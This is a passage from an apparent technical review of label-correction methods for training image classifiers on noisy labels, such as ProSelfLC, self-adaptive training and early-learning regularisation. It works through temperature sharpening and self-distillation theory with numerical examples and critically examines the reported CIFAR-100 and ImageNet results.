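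Under heavy symmetric noise, the rule sets a lower epsilon. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a network in its averaging phase gives the right class a probability of about 0.6, and its confidence on the entropy measure is 0.33. Epsilon therefore stays below one third, which is too low to change any label. With a hundred classes the limit is 0.46, still too low. The network has the right answer for most mislabelled images at this point, but its predictions are not confident enough to correct the labels. Asymmetric noise produces more confident averages. If 40% of a class's labels go to one other class out of a hundred, the averaged prediction gives an epsilon of 0.84 at the end of training, just enough to overrule the wrong labels.

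The global part has a different weakness: it depends on training time, not on how much the network has memorised. Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network was averaging after five epochs out of 200, and by the end it had memorised nearly all its wrong labels. A rule that shifts trust to the network at epoch 100 could easily do so after the network has fitted the wrong labels. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by tuning Γ and B, along with the optimiser's settings, on a fifth of the training data with trusted labels, so the schedule uses some clean data, though not to train the network. In their CIFAR-100 runs, the handover also coincides with the first tenfold cut in the learning rate, at step 15,000 of 30,000.

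To test the two parts, they compared the full rule with the global part alone and with a fixed epsilon on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise. The 40% applies to two of the five classes in each group of similar classes, so only about 16% of all labels are wrong. Of the fixed values they tried (0.125, 0.25 and 0.5), 0.5 did best, with a final accuracy of 61.0%. The full rule reached 66.8% to 67.9%, depending on B. They plot curves for the global part alone but don't give accuracies, so it is hard to judge how much the local part adds.

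The fixed values also stopped at 0.5. At that setting the target's top class can never change, so the fixed version could not relabel any example. The comparison shows that the full rule beats a small constant, but leaves open whether it would beat a larger one that starts after a warm-up.

The steepness B mattered little in most settings. At 60% symmetric noise, accuracy stayed between 47.4% and 47.7% for values of B from 8 to 14, then fell to 32.3% at 16. Wang and colleagues observe that smaller values do better when noise is heavier, which makes sense if a steep curve shifts trust to the model's predictions before they are accurate enough. However, they used a fixed random seed, so the drop at 16 could also be due to chance.

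### Judging the label instead of the prediction

Nothing in the ProSelfLC trust formula depends on the given label, so epsilon is 0.81 whether a confident network agrees with the annotator or not. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, had earlier set the trust to an estimate of the probability that the label is wrong. (Wang and colleagues call ProSelfLC the first method to trust a network's own knowledge "progressively and adaptively", but this earlier trust also varied by example and changed every epoch.)

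The estimate comes from the losses. Networks usually fit wrong labels later than right ones, so for a while the mislabelled images have higher losses. After each epoch, Arazo and colleagues compute the ordinary cross-entropy of every training image, rescale the losses to run from 0 to 1, and fit a mixture of two beta distributions to them, one for clean labels and one for wrong ones. They chose beta distributions because the clean losses bunch up near zero, which a bell curve describes poorly. Bayes' rule then turns each image's loss into a probability. If 40% of the images belong to the high-loss group, and a certain loss is three times as common in that group as in the other, the probability that the label is wrong is

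$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} = 0.67$$

That number becomes epsilon for the image. The method needs no clean data. However, a difficult photograph with a correct label also has a high loss, so the method can put a lot of trust in a poor prediction. ProSelfLC leaves such a photograph's label unchanged if the network's confidence is low.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images at the end of training. The noise level is the share of labels redrawn from all ten classes.

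| Method | No noise | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.7 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 25.3 |
| Soft bootstrapping, fixed 0.05 | 93.9 | 81.7 | 55.9 | 24.8 |
| Hard bootstrapping, fixed 0.2 | 93.8 | 81.4 | 56.4 | 25.7 |
| Soft, trust estimated per image | 93.4 | 83.3 | 57.0 | 27.8 |
| Hard, trust estimated per image | 92.9 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 |

Fixed trust in the network's own predictions had no effect. Estimated trust helped a little with soft targets and, at 80% noise, a great deal with hard ones. The gradient explains the difference, at least if the target is treated as a constant. A soft target only slows the prediction's drift towards the label. As the prediction drifts, the loss falls, so the estimated chance that the label is wrong also falls, and the trust shrinks. A hard target stops the drift if epsilon, the weight on the network's own prediction, is above 0.5. At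 an epsilon of 0.8, the target for the cat photograph mislabelled "fox" is 0.8 "cat" and 0.2 "fox", so the prediction for "cat" can fall from 0.95 to 0.8 but no further. At an epsilon of 0.2, the target for "cat" is 0.2, so the prediction falls below 0.5, the network's top class becomes "fox", and the target becomes a pure "fox" label.

At 50% noise, all five methods peaked at 84.8% earlier in training, so even the hard version finished twenty points below the peak of ordinary training. Arazo and colleagues exceeded that peak by adding mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. At 50% noise the combination ended at 91.9%, compared with 77.6% for mixup alone, and at 80% noise it ended at 86.6%, compared with 46.7%.

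The combination also needed a penalty, borrowed from joint optimisation, that encourages the average prediction to spread over the classes. Without it, a network whose targets come mostly from its own predictions can lower its loss by predicting the same class for everything. At 90% noise, training failed despite the penalty and ended at 9.9% accuracy, which is chance.

Real label noise was harder. On Clothing1M, the method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with over 69% for ordinary training and 72.2% for joint optimisation. The network for this dataset starts from weights trained on ImageNet and, according to Arazo and colleagues, fits the noisy labels so easily in one epoch that the losses stop being a useful guide.

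### Averaging predictions over time

In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) store a target for each image and update it during training. They object to mixing the model's current prediction into the given label for two reasons. The prediction fluctuates from one epoch to the next, partly because training randomly crops and flips the images. And if the prediction has a fixed weight epsilon of, say, 0.2, the true class of a mislabelled image can never get more than 0.2 of the target, when it should get nearly all of it.

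The stored target starts as the given label and stays there for 60 epochs. After that, each epoch replaces it with nine-tenths of itself and one-tenth of the new prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the label's share after n updates is 0.9 to the power n, which gives a trust of

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.9^n$$

Trust passes 0.5 after seven updates and 0.9 after 22, and by the end of a 200-epoch run the label's share is practically zero. For the cat photograph, the target's top class changes at the eighth update. As in joint optimisation, trust depends on how long training has run, but here it increases gradually. If the network keeps changing its prediction for an image, the target ends up spread across classes.

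Huang and colleagues use that blur to weight each image by the largest probability in its stored target. An image has full weight while its target is the given label, roughly half when the target is split evenly between the label and the predicted class, and more again if the predictions settle on a new class. Confidence therefore affects how much an image counts, but not how fast its label changes.

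The stored target also changes more slowly than a freshly computed one. Each update moves it only a tenth of the way towards the current prediction, so if the network makes a mistake on one image, the old target pulls the prediction back. In the CIFAR-10 runs with 40% random labels, accuracy on the noisy training set levelled off near the share of clean labels instead of climbing to 100%, which suggests that the network did not learn most of the wrong labels.

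These are test accuracies in percent for a 34-layer residual network. Huang and colleagues reran joint optimisation from its published code.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with early stopping | 81.8 | 61.0 | 48.6 | 17.3 |
| Joint optimisation | 90.8 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 17.2 |
| Self-adaptive training | 92.6 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 38.7 |

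Joint optimisation nearly kept up on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise but fell far behind on CIFAR-100, where its predictions were presumably much less accurate when they replaced the labels. Self-adaptive training did worse than ordinary training only for networks about a tenth the size of a standard 18-layer network, which were too small to learn useful predictions.

All these results come from evenly spread noise. The choice of sixty epochs is also a guess about when predictions are good enough, and the method does not test it.

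### Cancelling the pull of a wrong label

Early-learning regularisation keeps the given labels and adds a term to the loss that counteracts the wrong ones. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) first proves that even a linear classifier can memorise wrong labels. The proof uses two clusters of points, with a share of the labels replaced at random. At first every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction the classifier learns. Once it has learned that direction, the correctly labelled examples contribute almost nothing, while the mislabelled ones contribute more than before. If the points have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples, the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

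A remedy therefore has to do two jobs: keep the clean examples pulling after the network has fitted them, and neutralise the rest. Let p̄ be a probability vector built from the network's past predictions on an image. The new loss is

$$L = H(q, p) + \lambda \ln(1 - s), \qquad s = \sum_k p_k \bar{p}_k$$

The sum s is close to 1 when the present and past predictions are confident and agree, which makes the second term very negative. Training can therefore lower the loss by staying with the earlier prediction. The slope on logit k, after simplifying the formula in the paper, is

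$$p_k - q_k + \lambda\, p_k\, \frac{s - \bar{p}_k}{1 - s}$$

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy. The added term is negative for any class whose past probability exceeds s, so it raises that class's logit. In practice, this is the class the network has favoured so far.

Take the cat photograph once more, with present and past predictions both at [0.95, 0.01, 0.04] and a λ of 3 for illustration. A negative slope raises a logit:

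| Label and loss | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fox", cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.96 |
| "Fox", with the added term | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| "Cat", cross-entropy | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "Cat", with the added term | −1.41 | 0.29 | 1.12 |

With cross-entropy alone, the wrong label pulls the cat logit down nineteen times as hard as the right label pulls it up. With the added term, both photographs pull it up, and the correctly labelled one pulls harder.

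The logarithm keeps this working late in training. As the present and past predictions both approach certainty about "cat", the added term on the cat logit approaches −λ/2 instead of fading to zero. The wrong label's contribution to the gradient on that logit approaches 1, so a λ of about 2 is enough to cancel it. Liu and colleagues considered penalising the KL divergence between present and past predictions instead, but found that this led the network to overfit the stored predictions. The KL penalty also has zero slope whenever the present and past predictions match, so it provides no counterforce when it would be most useful.

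This method has no epsilon. The strength λ plays a similar part and is the same for every image. The main safeguard is timing, because the past predictions have to be right before memorisation starts. If p̄ already wrongly favours "fox", the added term holds the network to "fox" just as firmly as it would to the right label. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, early-learning regularisation came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracies that self-adaptive training reached in its own tests on CIFAR-10 at 40% and 60% symmetric noise. The set-ups differ too much for this gap to show which method is better. Both methods use past predictions, which the current update cannot change.

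### Newer ways to set the trust

Recent work mostly looks for better evidence about each label. *LiNC* (2026) gives every training image a trust value of its own, alongside a Gaussian mixture model. In this report's notation the loss on one image is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(-\ln p_y) + \varepsilon H(p)$$

where p_y is the probability of the given label. If epsilon moved so as to lower this loss and nothing else constrained it, it would rise whenever the label's loss exceeds the entropy of the prediction. That is a sensible test, since it asks whether the label is more surprising than the network's own uncertainty would lead one to expect. For the cat photograph labelled "fox" the loss is 3.22 and the entropy 0.22, so trust in the prediction grows. With the right label the loss is 0.05 and trust shrinks. A hard photograph correctly labelled "cat", with a prediction of [0.40, 0.35, 0.25], has a loss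 of 0.92 and an entropy of 1.08, so the label wins there too.

The test combines the loss that Arazo and colleagues used with the entropy that ProSelfLC uses. It still fails once the model has memorised a wrong label, because that label's loss is then close to zero. Because LiNC treats the prediction in the target as a constant, it only reduces the influence of suspect labels, as soft bootstrapping does.

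CANOLA, the method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), tries to make a network's predictions reliable before using them to correct labels. It first trains the network with forward correction, using estimated error probabilities, then gradually refines the observed labels by blending them with the network's predictions. Forward correction is weak against memorisation, and the blend has the same weakness.

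The most cautious design checks how good its corrections are on a clean validation set. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) trains a second network that takes an image's features and its noisy label and outputs a corrected distribution. Each round of training produces a new correction, and the target is a weighted mixture of the original noisy label and all the corrections so far. Because the weights could all go to the single best component, the best mixture is never worse, in expectation, than the noisy label alone, and adding rounds cannot make it worse.

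That guarantee applies to weights chosen using the true expected error. Weights fitted to a limited validation set can be wrong, most likely for rare classes with few clean examples. Still, this is the only one of these methods that can detect a confident but wrong correction before it enters the target, because it uses clean labels.

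## Why can sharpening the model's own predictions make better targets?

Methods that use only confident predictions do little for a network whose predictions are correct but low in confidence, and heavy label noise lowers confidence. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their 2022 version of ProSelfLC. To correct it, they sharpen the network's prediction with a temperature below 1 before mixing it into the target. The theory of noise-tolerant losses provides a separate argument for near one-hot outputs. Theories of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture, support sharpening only under certain conditions.

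### Accurate but unsure

Wang and colleagues subtract a network's accuracy from its mean confidence, so a negative score means the network is underconfident. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and symmetric noise, and scored saved copies on the test images, the correctly labelled training images and the mislabelled ones. On all three sets, accuracy was far higher than confidence before the network started to fit the noise, and the gap was wider at 40% noise than at 20%. The gap peaked at around step 21,000 of 39,000, when memorisation began, soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

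A simple calculation suggests why the gap grows. Suppose a network's confidence equals the chance that its predicted class matches the noisy label. At 40% noise, a correct prediction matches the label 60% of the time, and a wrong prediction almost never does. The best test accuracy in the 40% noise run was 63.0%, so the network's confidence would be about 38%. The accuracies below come from Wang and colleagues' runs with ordinary cross-entropy, and the other columns follow from the calculation.

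| Noise rate | Best test accuracy (%) | Expected confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.4 | 54.8 | 14 |
| 40% | 63.0 | 38.0 | 25 |
| 60% | 55.9 | 22.6 | 33 |

The network in this calculation is perfectly calibrated to the labels it trains on, but underconfident relative to the true classes.

The score averages over all images, so opposite errors can cancel. At the end of training with 40% noise, the network's accuracy was 47.6% and its mean largest probability was 48.7%, so the gap had nearly closed, even though accuracy had fallen 15 points from its peak. By then, the network was overconfident about mislabelled training images and underconfident about clean ones.

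### What the temperature changes

To sharpen a prediction, Wang and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature T between 0 and 1 before applying the softmax:

$$p_{T,k} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sharpening with temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them. This keeps the ranking of the classes the same, so the accuracy of the predictions doesn't change.

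In its averaging phase, Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network predicted the correct digit for 95.7% of its mislabelled images, but its mean confidence was only 0.61. Sharpening would have brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. If the remaining 0.39 is spread evenly over the nine other digits, a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.61 to 0.957, which matches the accuracy.

In label correction, the sharpened prediction p_T replaces p in the target. If the software treats the target as a constant, the slope of the loss on the logits is

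$$p - (1-\varepsilon)q - \varepsilon p_T = (1-\varepsilon)(p-q) + \varepsilon(p-p_T)$$

The first term is the same weakened pull towards the given label that label correction has at temperature 1. The second term, ε(p − p_T), is zero at temperature 1. Sharpening raises the probability of the network's top class, so the second term is negative for that class and training raises its logit. Label correction with a constant target therefore rewards confidence once the prediction is sharpened.

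For an averaging network with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, sharpening with a temperature of 0.5 raises the predicted probability of "cat" on every cat photograph from 0.6 to 0.953. The table shows the slope of the loss with respect to the cat logit at an epsilon of 0.8. Training raises the logit when this slope is negative.

| Photographs | Ordinary cross-entropy | Correction, T = 1 | Correction, T = 0.5 |
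|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" (60%) | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Labelled as another class (40%) | 0.60 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |

In the first two columns, the upward and downward pulls on the cat logit cancel, so confidence stays at 0.6. With sharpening, even the mislabelled photographs raise the cat logit. If ε stays at 0.8, confidence settles at about 0.92, close to 1 − η(1 − ε).

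Sharpening can also keep the prediction for a single photograph from drifting all the way to a wrong label, even when the network is able to fit that photograph on its own. Sharpened targets fall between soft targets at temperature 1, which never stop this drift, and hard targets, which can stop it when epsilon is above 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, epsilon has to exceed about 0.83 to stop the drift. At 0.4, one of the temperatures that Wang and colleagues tried, an epsilon of 0.8 is enough, and a prediction that starts at 0.95 for "cat" settles at about 0.75. ProSelfLC lowers epsilon as the prediction becomes less confident, which weakens this protection.

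The size of epsilon also depends on whether we compute confidence from p or p_T. Wang and colleagues write the trust as a function of p, and say that p_T replaces p when correcting the labels. If we follow the formula literally and use p, an averaging network with a hundred classes and 40% symmetric noise never gets an epsilon above 0.46, so its sharpened predictions cannot change any target's top class. Using p_T instead raises the limit to 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5.

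In their experiments, sharpening improved the accuracy of ProSelfLC and soft bootstrapping but did not help the confidence penalty. Lower temperatures worked better as the noise rate rose, as expected from the widening gap.

### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

Ghosh and colleagues published a condition in 2017 under which a loss tolerates symmetric noise. Let L_k be the loss on an image if its label is class k, let y be the true class, and let C be the sum of L_k over all K classes. Averaged over symmetric noise, the loss is

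$$\Big(1 - \frac{K\eta}{K-1}\Big)L_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\,C$$

If C is the same for every prediction, the second term is a constant. The noise then only rescales the clean loss, and the best prediction stays the same as long as the true class is still the most common label.

Cross-entropy fails this condition. With three classes, C is 4.83 for the prediction [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] and 9.23 for [0.98, 0.01, 0.01]. At 40% noise, the formula gives the clean loss a weight of 0.4 and C a weight of 0.2. Moving from the first prediction to the second therefore lowers the weighted clean loss by 0.08 nats but raises the weighted C term by 0.88. Symmetric noise thus penalises confidence, which is another way to see why networks make less confident predictions before they memorise the noisy labels.

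Absolute error meets the condition. The summed absolute difference between the one-hot label and the prediction is 2(1 − p_y), and adding this up over all K possible labels always gives 2(K − 1). But its gradient on the labelled logit has size 2p_y(1 − p_y), which is close to zero when p_y is small. An untrained network with a hundred classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Labels with low predicted probability therefore have little effect on training. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the network has not yet learned, so absolute error underfits, as noise-tolerant losses usually do.

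A loss can also have a constant sum over the possible labels if we restrict the predictions instead of changing the loss. Suppose the network may output only [0.98, 0.01, 0.01] and its reorderings. Cross-entropy then sums to 9.23 over the three labels for every permitted output, because the same three numbers appear each time. *Learning with Noisy Labels via Sparse Regularization* (2021) proves that restricting outputs to the reorderings of any fixed vector makes any loss robust to noisy labels. Its method approximates a restriction to one-hot vectors by sharpening the output and adding a penalty that favours predictions with few large entries. For example, the sum of the square roots of the probabilities is 1.53 for [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], 1.19 for [0.98, 0.01, 0.01] and 1 for a one-hot vector.

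The theorem requires the network to be equally confident about every image, but that confidence need not be high. Outputs that are all reorderings of [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] satisfy it as well as one-hot outputs do, and the paper suggests a fixed smoothed vector as future work. One-hot outputs are convenient because sharpening pushes every prediction towards one of them.

Sharpened outputs can cause underfitting too. Suppose the averaging network again puts 0.6 on "cat" for a photograph correctly labelled "cat". Ordinary cross-entropy raises the cat logit with strength 0.40. If the loss uses the output sharpened at a temperature of 0.5, the strength is only 0.09, because the sharpened output is already at 0.95. The network therefore gets little further training from an image it is still unsure about. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar drawback in *ε-Softmax*. Their method modifies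 the softmax output so that it lies within a chosen distance ε of a one-hot vector (ε is not a mixing weight here), and they prove a bound on how much noise can harm almost any loss used with it. Because the change may slightly reduce how well a network fits clean data, they combine it with a loss that meets the constant-sum condition.

Like the guarantees for loss correction, these guarantees concern the loss averaged over the noise, so they don't rule out memorisation. Sparse regularisation and ε-softmax change the output that enters the loss, whereas ProSelfLC changes only the copy of the prediction in the target. The theory therefore supports sharp predictions in general but does not prove that ProSelfLC's targets are robust.

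### When soft labels are essential

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, prove that a student can recover from errors that its teacher memorised. For a range of noise rates η (37.5% to 46.1% with one setting of the regularisation), the teacher gets every mislabelled example wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − η, while the student is 100% accurate. Below this range the teacher is already accurate, and above it the student fails too.

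The analysis makes the strong assumptions that there are two equally common classes and unlimited data, that the features of different classes are at right angles, and that any two training examples of the same class are equally similar. Das and Sanghavi acknowledge that the last assumption looks strong, and offer experiments suggesting that a version holding only on average would give similar predictions.

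The student in this proof learns from the teacher's soft predictions at temperature 1, and sharpening them fully would remove the benefit. The teacher's top class for every training example is the given label, even when that label is wrong. Full sharpening would therefore reproduce the original noisy labels, and the student would make the same mistakes as the teacher.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula that shows what the soft labels contribute. After r rounds of training, where the first round produces the teacher, the prediction for an image is

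$$a^r q + (b^r - a^r)\,m + (1-b^r)\,u$$

Here q is the image's given label, m is the average label of all images with the same true class, u is the uniform distribution, and a and b are constants. The first term represents what the model has memorised about this image. If a is smaller than b, that term fades faster than the influence of the class average.

With three classes, 40% symmetric noise, an a of 0.4 and a b of 0.9, the probabilities are:

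| Model | "Cat", for a cat labelled "fox" | "Fox", for the same photograph | "Cat", for a correctly labelled cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Student | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The student classifies the mislabelled photograph correctly but becomes less confident about the correctly labelled one. Das and Sanghavi's proof has the same trade-off: accuracy rises, but confidence on correctly labelled points falls.

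Das and Sanghavi also found that it can help to set the mixing weight above 1, which gives the original label a negative weight. In the example above, an epsilon of 1.5 turns the teacher's prediction for the mislabelled cat into the target [0.5, 0.2, 0.3], in which "cat" has the largest value. The negative weight on "fox" cancels most of what the teacher had memorised. They tested this by training a new final layer on top of fixed, pretrained networks, with 50% of the labels wrong. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, the student beat the teacher by 8.5 points at an epsilon of 1 and by 10.0 at 1.5. On Food-101 with a residual network, values above 1 made almost no difference.

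*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) extends this to negative weights. For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, it proves that the best epsilon is positive when a stronger penalty would reduce the teacher's test error and negative when a weaker one would. With the best epsilon, the student beats the teacher at every penalty strength except where the teacher's error curve is flat. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies students that learn from the teacher's predictions on fresh, unlabelled inputs. It proves that mixing predictions can beat both the teacher and a student trained on its predictions alone, including in two-class logistic regression, but that the teacher's outputs and the unlabelled inputs are not enough to identify the best mixing weight. Neither result is about sharpening,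 and both suggest that much of the benefit of self-distillation comes from correcting the strength of regularisation.

### When hard labels are enough

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) come closer to defending sharpening in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. They analyse a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points, some with flipped labels, and tune the regularisation and the temperature of the teacher's labels for the lowest test error. With plenty of noise and data, hard labels gave nearly all the improvement from self-distillation. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage with little noise or few examples, but the total gain in those cases was small. Without any noise, self-distillation improved a version with squared error by less than 0.4 percentage points. They conclude that self-distillation helps mainly by removing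 label errors, and that the finer information in soft labels matters much less.

Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not yet give a rigorous proof, although simulations agreed with the calculation. They also tested self-distillation on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, training only the last layer of a pretrained network. It gained about five points with a medium-sized training set, and hard labels still gave a considerable benefit.

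*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining a model on its own hard predictions can improve its accuracy. The proof covers two classes that a straight boundary can separate, a noise rate close to 50%, and a limited range of training set sizes. With 100 features and 45% noise, that range is roughly 92,000 to a million examples, ignoring constant factors. Retraining helps because the first model is often right about mislabelled points far from the boundary. In the paper's illustration, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were widely separated, but gave no improvement when they were closer together.

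Hard labels fail in Das and Sanghavi's setting because the teacher has memorised its wrong labels, so its top class can't correct them. They work in these two settings because the teacher predicts the correct class for many mislabelled examples, and its top class provides most of the information needed to train the student. Sharpening is therefore useful before memorisation, which is when Wang and colleagues found networks most underconfident.

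Das and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule, retraining the model only on examples where its prediction matches the given label. On CIFAR-100, with labels randomised to protect privacy, this improved accuracy by 6.4 points. It also worked better than selecting examples by the model's confidence.

### How sharp should the target be?

Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derive the best target for a two-class problem similar to the one Takanami and colleagues studied. It is neither the hard label nor a fixed mixture. It is the probability of the true class given both the model's score s and the noisy label, which they rescale to run from −1 to 1. If the classes are equally common and the noisy label is "fox", the log-odds of "cat" are

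$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{fox})} = c\,s - \ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

If the label is "cat", the minus sign becomes a plus. The constant c converts the model's raw score into a calibrated probability, so it acts as a temperature.

Suppose the model's score, after this conversion, gives "cat" a 95% chance. A contrary label lowers that to 83% if the noise rate is 20%, but only to 93% if it is 40%. If the score gives "cat" a 60% chance, a contrary label at 40% noise makes the two classes equally likely. The right amount of sharpening therefore makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on true classes, and further sharpening discards information about which predictions are doubtful.

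Javanmard and colleagues also built a practical version for training the last layer of a pretrained network, and it beat earlier retraining methods when noise was high. The formula treats the model's score and the noisy label as separate pieces of evidence, and their algorithm includes correction terms to keep them separate. Ordinary training lacks these terms, so once a network has memorised the wrong label "fox" for a photograph of a cat, its prediction repeats that label and the formula counts the same mistake twice.

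## Does a confident learner generalise worse?

Networks that memorise wrong labels end up confident and inaccurate, so it is tempting to blame the confidence. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both act on that diagnosis. In the 2021 ProSelfLC paper, Wang and colleagues argue against it:

1. When some training labels are wrong, smoothing and the confidence penalty raise the entropy of a network's predictions, and accuracy on clean test images improves.
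2. ProSelfLC, which trusts the network's own confident predictions more as training goes on, gives the lowest entropy of the methods compared and the highest accuracy.
3. Confidence therefore does no harm by itself. The harm comes from confidence in the wrong classes.

They conclude cautiously that "a learner's confidence does not necessarily weaken its generalisation performance". One confident network that generalises well is enough to establish this. But in defending entropy minimisation, they also claim that rewarding confidence works better than penalising it. That is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that the confidence itself helped, rather than merely accompanying something else that did.

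### Results from 2021

Wang and colleagues trained a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 for 30,000 steps. The table gives its final accuracy on clean test images, in percent, for the best setting of each method. Bootstrapping here means the soft version with a fixed epsilon.

| Method | No noise | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 30% | Asymmetric 40% | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 60% |
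|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.0 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| Label smoothing | 69.9 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 46.5 |
| Confidence penalty | 69.5 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 44.1 |
| Bootstrapping | 69.1 | 66.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| ProSelfLC | 70.3 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 47.7 |

The argument is based on the runs with 40% asymmetric noise. In those runs, the two methods that raise entropy beat cross-entropy by about five points and bootstrapping by three to four, so among these four methods higher entropy went with better generalisation. ProSelfLC, however, finished 2.9 points ahead of smoothing with the lowest entropy on both correctly labelled and mislabelled training images. It reproduced only about 12% of the wrong labels and predicted the true class for about 88% of the mislabelled images, so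 most of its confidence was in the right classes.

This is also the noise setting where ProSelfLC has its largest lead. Under symmetric noise it leads by 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 points, with the penalty, bootstrapping and smoothing as the respective runners-up. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. The symmetric results show that ProSelfLC is competitive, but they are too weak to support a conclusion about entropy.

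On ImageNet with its original labels, a 50-layer network reached 75.5% with cross-entropy, 75.8% with bootstrapping and 76.0% with ProSelfLC. Smoothing lowered accuracy to 74.9–75.3% and the penalty to 74.6–75.2%, and both did worse as epsilon rose. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for rewarding confidence even without noise. But ProSelfLC's gain over cross-entropy is half a point, or 250 of the 50,000 test images, and light smoothing raised accuracy by 0.9 points in their own results on clean CIFAR-100.

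On Clothing1M, whose label errors occur naturally, accuracy was 71.8% with cross-entropy, 72.3% with bootstrapping, 72.4% with the penalty, 72.6% with smoothing and 73.4% with ProSelfLC. Wei and colleagues separately tested smoothing on the same dataset and got 73.4% with the best positive weight. ProSelfLC's lead over smoothing is thus the same size as the gap between the two teams' results for smoothing. The 2022 version of ProSelfLC added a test on protein data with noisy labels, where the method reached 92.2% accuracy.

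### Tuning, seeds and replication

Wang and colleagues tuned every method on the same trusted fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images, so the procedure does not obviously favour ProSelfLC. But that fifth contains 10,000 clean labels, which many people with a noisy dataset would not have. The 2026 method in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* counts as one that needs clean data, yet its main CIFAR experiments use only 5,000 clean images, both to train its correction network and to pick settings.

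The reported figures also look like best cases. Four of the methods have a setting to tune, and the 2021 paper gives test accuracy for each value tried, at six combinations of noise type and rate. All 24 headline figures equal the highest test accuracy among the values tried, which would rarely happen if the values had been chosen on a separate validation set. The paper also tried five values for ProSelfLC but only three for each rival.

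With 40% asymmetric noise, the choice of ProSelfLC setting doesn't affect the ranking, because its worst setting scored 66.8% and the best label smoothing result was 65.0%. The choice does affect the ranking with symmetric noise. With 20% symmetric noise, ProSelfLC's five settings scored between 63.7% and 64.8%, and the best confidence penalty result was 64.0%. With 40% symmetric noise, they scored between 57.7% and 59.3%, and bootstrapping scored 59.0%.

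The methods that raise entropy, label smoothing and the confidence penalty, may have needed stronger settings than they got. The largest epsilon tried was 0.5, which worked best for the penalty at every noise level and for smoothing at every level of symmetric noise. At 60% symmetric noise, raising epsilon from 0.25 to 0.5 lifted smoothing's accuracy from 40.9% to 46.5%, 1.2 points below ProSelfLC. There is no sign in the results that accuracy had stopped rising.

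Each run used one fixed random seed, so the results do not show how much accuracy would vary between runs. The training recipe also matters. At 20% asymmetric noise, plain cross-entropy scored 66.6% in this set-up, while the best of the five specialised noisy-label methods whose results Wang and colleagues took from an earlier paper scored 65.6%. Comparisons among their own runs are therefore more informative than comparisons with the earlier paper's figures.

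No independent group seems to have replicated the ProSelfLC experiments. Later work tends to cite the method without rerunning it. For example, *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* lists ProSelfLC among self-training methods that, it argues, often rely on heuristics without guarantees and can collapse as errors feed back into training. Its experiments compare its own method with others that use clean data. Its criticism is of the family of methods, and neither confirms nor contradicts ProSelfLC's reported results.

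### Label correction without high confidence

The best test of the argument comes from the 2022 version of ProSelfLC, which trains an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, with and without sharpening the predictions that go into the target. Sharpening changes confidence a great deal, so comparing the two settings helps separate the effects of label correction and confidence.

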